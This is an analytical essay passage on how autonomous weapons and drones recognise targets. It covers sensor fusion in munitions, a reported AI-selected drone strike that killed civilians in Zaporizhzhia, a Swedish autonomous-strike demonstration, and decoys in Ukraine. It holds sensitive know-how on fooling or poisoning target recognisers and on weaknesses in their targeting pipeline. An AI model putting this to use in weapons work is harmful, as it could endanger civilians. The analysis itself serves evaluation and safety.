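Some munitions have combined different kinds of sensor for decades. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which US forces used in Iraq in 2003, scatters small disc-shaped warheads over an area. Later versions pair an infrared sensor with a laser that measures the height of whatever lies below. StormBreaker, a glide bomb, has a radar, an infrared camera and a sensor for reflected laser light. LRASM, an anti-ship missile, combines a receiver for ships' radio and radar emissions with an infrared imager.

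The sensors in these combinations differ more in what they measure than two cameras do. Paint does not change an object's height, and a patch that confuses an infrared imager does not stop a ship's radar from transmitting. But not all of these combinations are evidence about neural networks. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon dates from before such networks took over image recognition. Seekers of that generation typically apply rules that engineers wrote, such as checking whether a spot is warm enough and stands high enough above the ground.

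An attacker cannot use PGD against a handful of fixed rules as they could against a network with millions of learned parameters, but the rules are not necessarily hard to satisfy. A heated box of the right height might pass, and so might a bus with a warm engine. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) gives an even simpler example, Israel's Harpy, which has been in service since the 1990s and can find and attack radar transmitters by itself. A decoy transmitter is an obvious countermeasure and requires no adversarial example. A good record for one of these weapons would therefore not show that fusion protects a neural network, nor are laboratory failures of neural networks evidence that these older seekers fail.

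Operational test reports on such weapons also need careful reading, because a hit does not always involve recognition. StormBreaker can follow a laser spot that someone points at the target, fly to coordinates, or use its radar and infrared camera to find and classify a vehicle. Only the third mode tests the recogniser, so an overall hit rate that mixes all three is weak evidence of how well it works.

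Suppose a report did give separate hit rates, 80% normally and 60% against smoke and decoys. The 20-point drop could mean that the radar had made up for a blinded infrared camera, or that both sensors had suffered somewhat. To measure the value of fusion, testers would have to repeat the shots with each sensor alone, which is expensive with live munitions. They could do it more cheaply by recording the sensor data in flight and running different versions of the software on the recordings. They would also need civilian vehicles on the range to find out whether the weapon mistakes them for targets.

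### A drone that chose its target in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators believe that software on board chose the final target. The New York Times reported their evidence, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises. The drone was one of about six flying together, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Wreckage of this type of drone, the Molniya, contained cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators who examined the code said it showed which kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

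They think an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it would by itself pick out an object such as a propane tank. According to *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a report by the Norwegian news agency NTB carried by Tu.no, nobody had previously documented a fully AI-controlled drone killing civilians. Both sides had used AI in drones before, but mainly to follow a target that an operator had chosen.

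When a drone's operator selects a tank on a screen, the software only has to keep following the same patch of the image. It doesn't have to classify the object as a tank, so a pattern that makes a classifier mislabel the tank as a truck may have no effect. The vehicle has to break the track to escape. Even high hit rates for such drones are therefore not evidence that their software can recognise targets under adversarial attack.

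The evidence for autonomy in the July strike is strong but indirect. The missing antennas and the radio silence make remote control unlikely. The computer is weaker evidence, because Nvidia told the newspaper that the modules have many uses. Reporters saw and photographed the modules from two other drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The claims about the code come from one side in the war.

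It is also unclear from these accounts whether the recogniser made a mistake. Tu.no reports that the drone hit a wall while trying to reach the petrol station and that its debris killed the three people. It may have identified a propane tank correctly but steered badly. If the investigators are right about what it had learned to attack, the danger to civilians came from the choice of target, and a more robust recogniser would only have made the drone better at finding propane tanks beside a public road.

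Several drones failed to explode, and Ukrainian experts could read their software because it was not encrypted. An enemy with this access can prepare white-box attacks, and Ukraine gained it within months of the first tests, which it dates to May. Neither account reports that Ukraine has used the code to design camouflage. In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine is also testing systems that select their own targets, and Meduza notes that no deaths from those attacks have come to light.

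### The Swedish demonstration

InternetUA, summarising a TechRadar article, gives a fuller technical description of a test in Sweden in January 2026. It reports that a small drone flew over a snowy test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had defined the mission and its limits, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. The original article, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), adds in its headline that the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

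Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the company that supplied the AI, explains how the system works:

1. A small detector, YOLOv8 Nano, finds and classifies vehicles in the camera image.
2. The software estimates each vehicle's distance from its size in the image and the known size of its type.
3. It ranks the detected vehicles with a weighted formula and selects the one with the highest score.
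4. If the camera loses the target, the drone flies to its last known position and keeps looking.
5. When the detector finds the target again with enough confidence, the drone steers towards it.

An error in the first step can spread through the others. The distance formula for a simple camera is

distance = f · W / w

where f is the focal length in pixels, W the real width of the object and w its width in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 4 metres long that fills 40 pixels is 100 metres away. If the detector mistakes it for a missile launcher 12 metres long, the software places it at 300 metres. A designer could turn this into a safeguard. The drone knows its own height and the direction of its camera, so on flat ground it can work out the distance without knowing the class, and a large disagreement between the two estimates would be a reason not to strike.

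The ranking creates another weakness, because the drone would attack a decoy that scores higher than the real vehicles even if the detector identified every real target correctly. But the memory in the fourth step makes hiding harder, like the running list of objects that RAND's researchers recommended after studying the Uber crash.

All of this ran on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, which is from the same family as the computers in the Russian drones. Each image took about 30 milliseconds, in which time the drone, flying at roughly 20 metres per second, moves 0.6 metres. An ensemble of three such detectors, run one after another, would supply only about 11 new detections a second to a steering loop that runs 30 to 50 times a second.

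Scaleout reports stable pursuit and position estimates within 1 to 2 metres, but it describes no test against decoys or adversarial patterns and gives no false-detection rate. The detector had difficulty in heavy fog. The company expects camouflage and new types of vehicle to make the model less accurate over time. Its remedy is to let military units train the model on what they encounter, combine the results and send the improved version to every drone.

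This amounts to adversarial training with the enemy supplying the examples, so the first drones to meet a new camouflage have no protection against it. It also depends on someone noticing the errors and labelling the images correctly. An enemy who knew about the arrangement could put misleading objects where the units collect their data, which is one of the eight points of attack on SABER's list. Because the units share what their models learn, a mistake learned by one model could then spread to all of them.

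The published accounts also differ on details. InternetUA identifies the drone as BAE Systems' ALMA, while Scaleout identifies it as the Airolit S1. Scaleout lists the target types as a launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, but the press report describes an engineering vehicle, which may have stood in for one of them. Scaleout's article opens with a drone that has no network connection, whereas InternetUA says a link stayed open throughout the exercise. BAE's press release about the event did not mention the hit.

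Even if every detail were certain, one successful strike would be weak evidence of reliability. A drone that succeeds only one time in ten will still sometimes succeed when people are watching. Showing with 95% confidence that a drone succeeds at least 90% of the time would take 29 successes in 29 independent trials. Showing with the same confidence that it mistakes fewer than 1% of harmless vehicles for targets would take about 300 encounters with such vehicles without an error. These results would apply only to conditions like those in the trials, not to deliberate attempts to fool the drone.

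### Decoys in the war

The best-documented decoys in the war in Ukraine are drones. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes the cheap, unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones that Russia sends along with its armed ones. They carry a Luneburg lens, which returns a strong radar echo, so they look enough like armed Shahed drones for air defences to treat them as a threat. Maurin cites media reports that they have made up half of the drones in Russian attacks. He served in the fighting around Pokrovsk and later founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in their success.

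His figures show why false targets can be worth creating. Suppose 50 of 100 incoming drones are $10,000 decoys, and the defender fires one interceptor at every drone.

| Price of one interceptor | Spent on shooting down decoys | Cost of the decoys |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $25 million | $0.5 million |
| $2,500 | $0.125 million | $0.5 million |

A defender firing expensive missiles gains a great deal by telling decoys from armed drones. Maurin gives a price of $2,500 for a Ukrainian interceptor drone. At that price, shooting at everything costs less than the decoys did, and the defender hardly needs to recognise them. This works in the air because the false targets are made of foam or plywood, but it does not work for a weapon that searches for vehicles on a road, where a false target may be a family car.

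Maurin also wants armies to use decoys against the software that sorts sensor data and selects targets. He calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". The reaction he saw himself came from people, when his unit made a false radio call and Russian soldiers came out of a bunker to check. He expects a new decoy to work best when the enemy first meets it, because software trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as a fake. This is plausible and agrees with laboratory results on retraining, but he offers it as a hypothesis.

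Reports from the war would be a poor test of the idea even if there were more of them. Camouflage that works often goes unnoticed. A drone that strikes a decoy may have been guided by its own software or by a human operator, and the wreckage does not always show which. Investigators learn most from drones that failed to explode, which may not be typical of the rest. Governments also choose what to release. Ukraine has reason to publicise a Russian drone that killed civilians, but neither side has reason to reveal which nets or decoys fool its own weapons.

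Wartime reports are also hard to interpret because they lack a comparison. Suppose an army reported that drones had hit 30 of 100 vehicles under camouflage nets. The nets could have worked well, or they could have made no difference because the drones also hit 30 of every 100 uncovered vehicles. Crews may also put nets on stationary vehicles, which are easier to find. Judging a defended recogniser would require hit rates for drones with and without the defence, against similar vehicles in the same period, and a count of the harmless objects the drones struck.

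Captured drones could supply some of this. Tu.no reports that investigators could see images the Russian drones had taken in flight, although Meduza describes them as terrain pictures loaded beforehand. If the modules do store camera images, Ukrainian engineers could run the captured recogniser on them, add nets, decoys or civilian vehicles to the scenes, and count its errors. They could then retrain a copy and repeat the test to see how adversarial training affects a recogniser used in combat.
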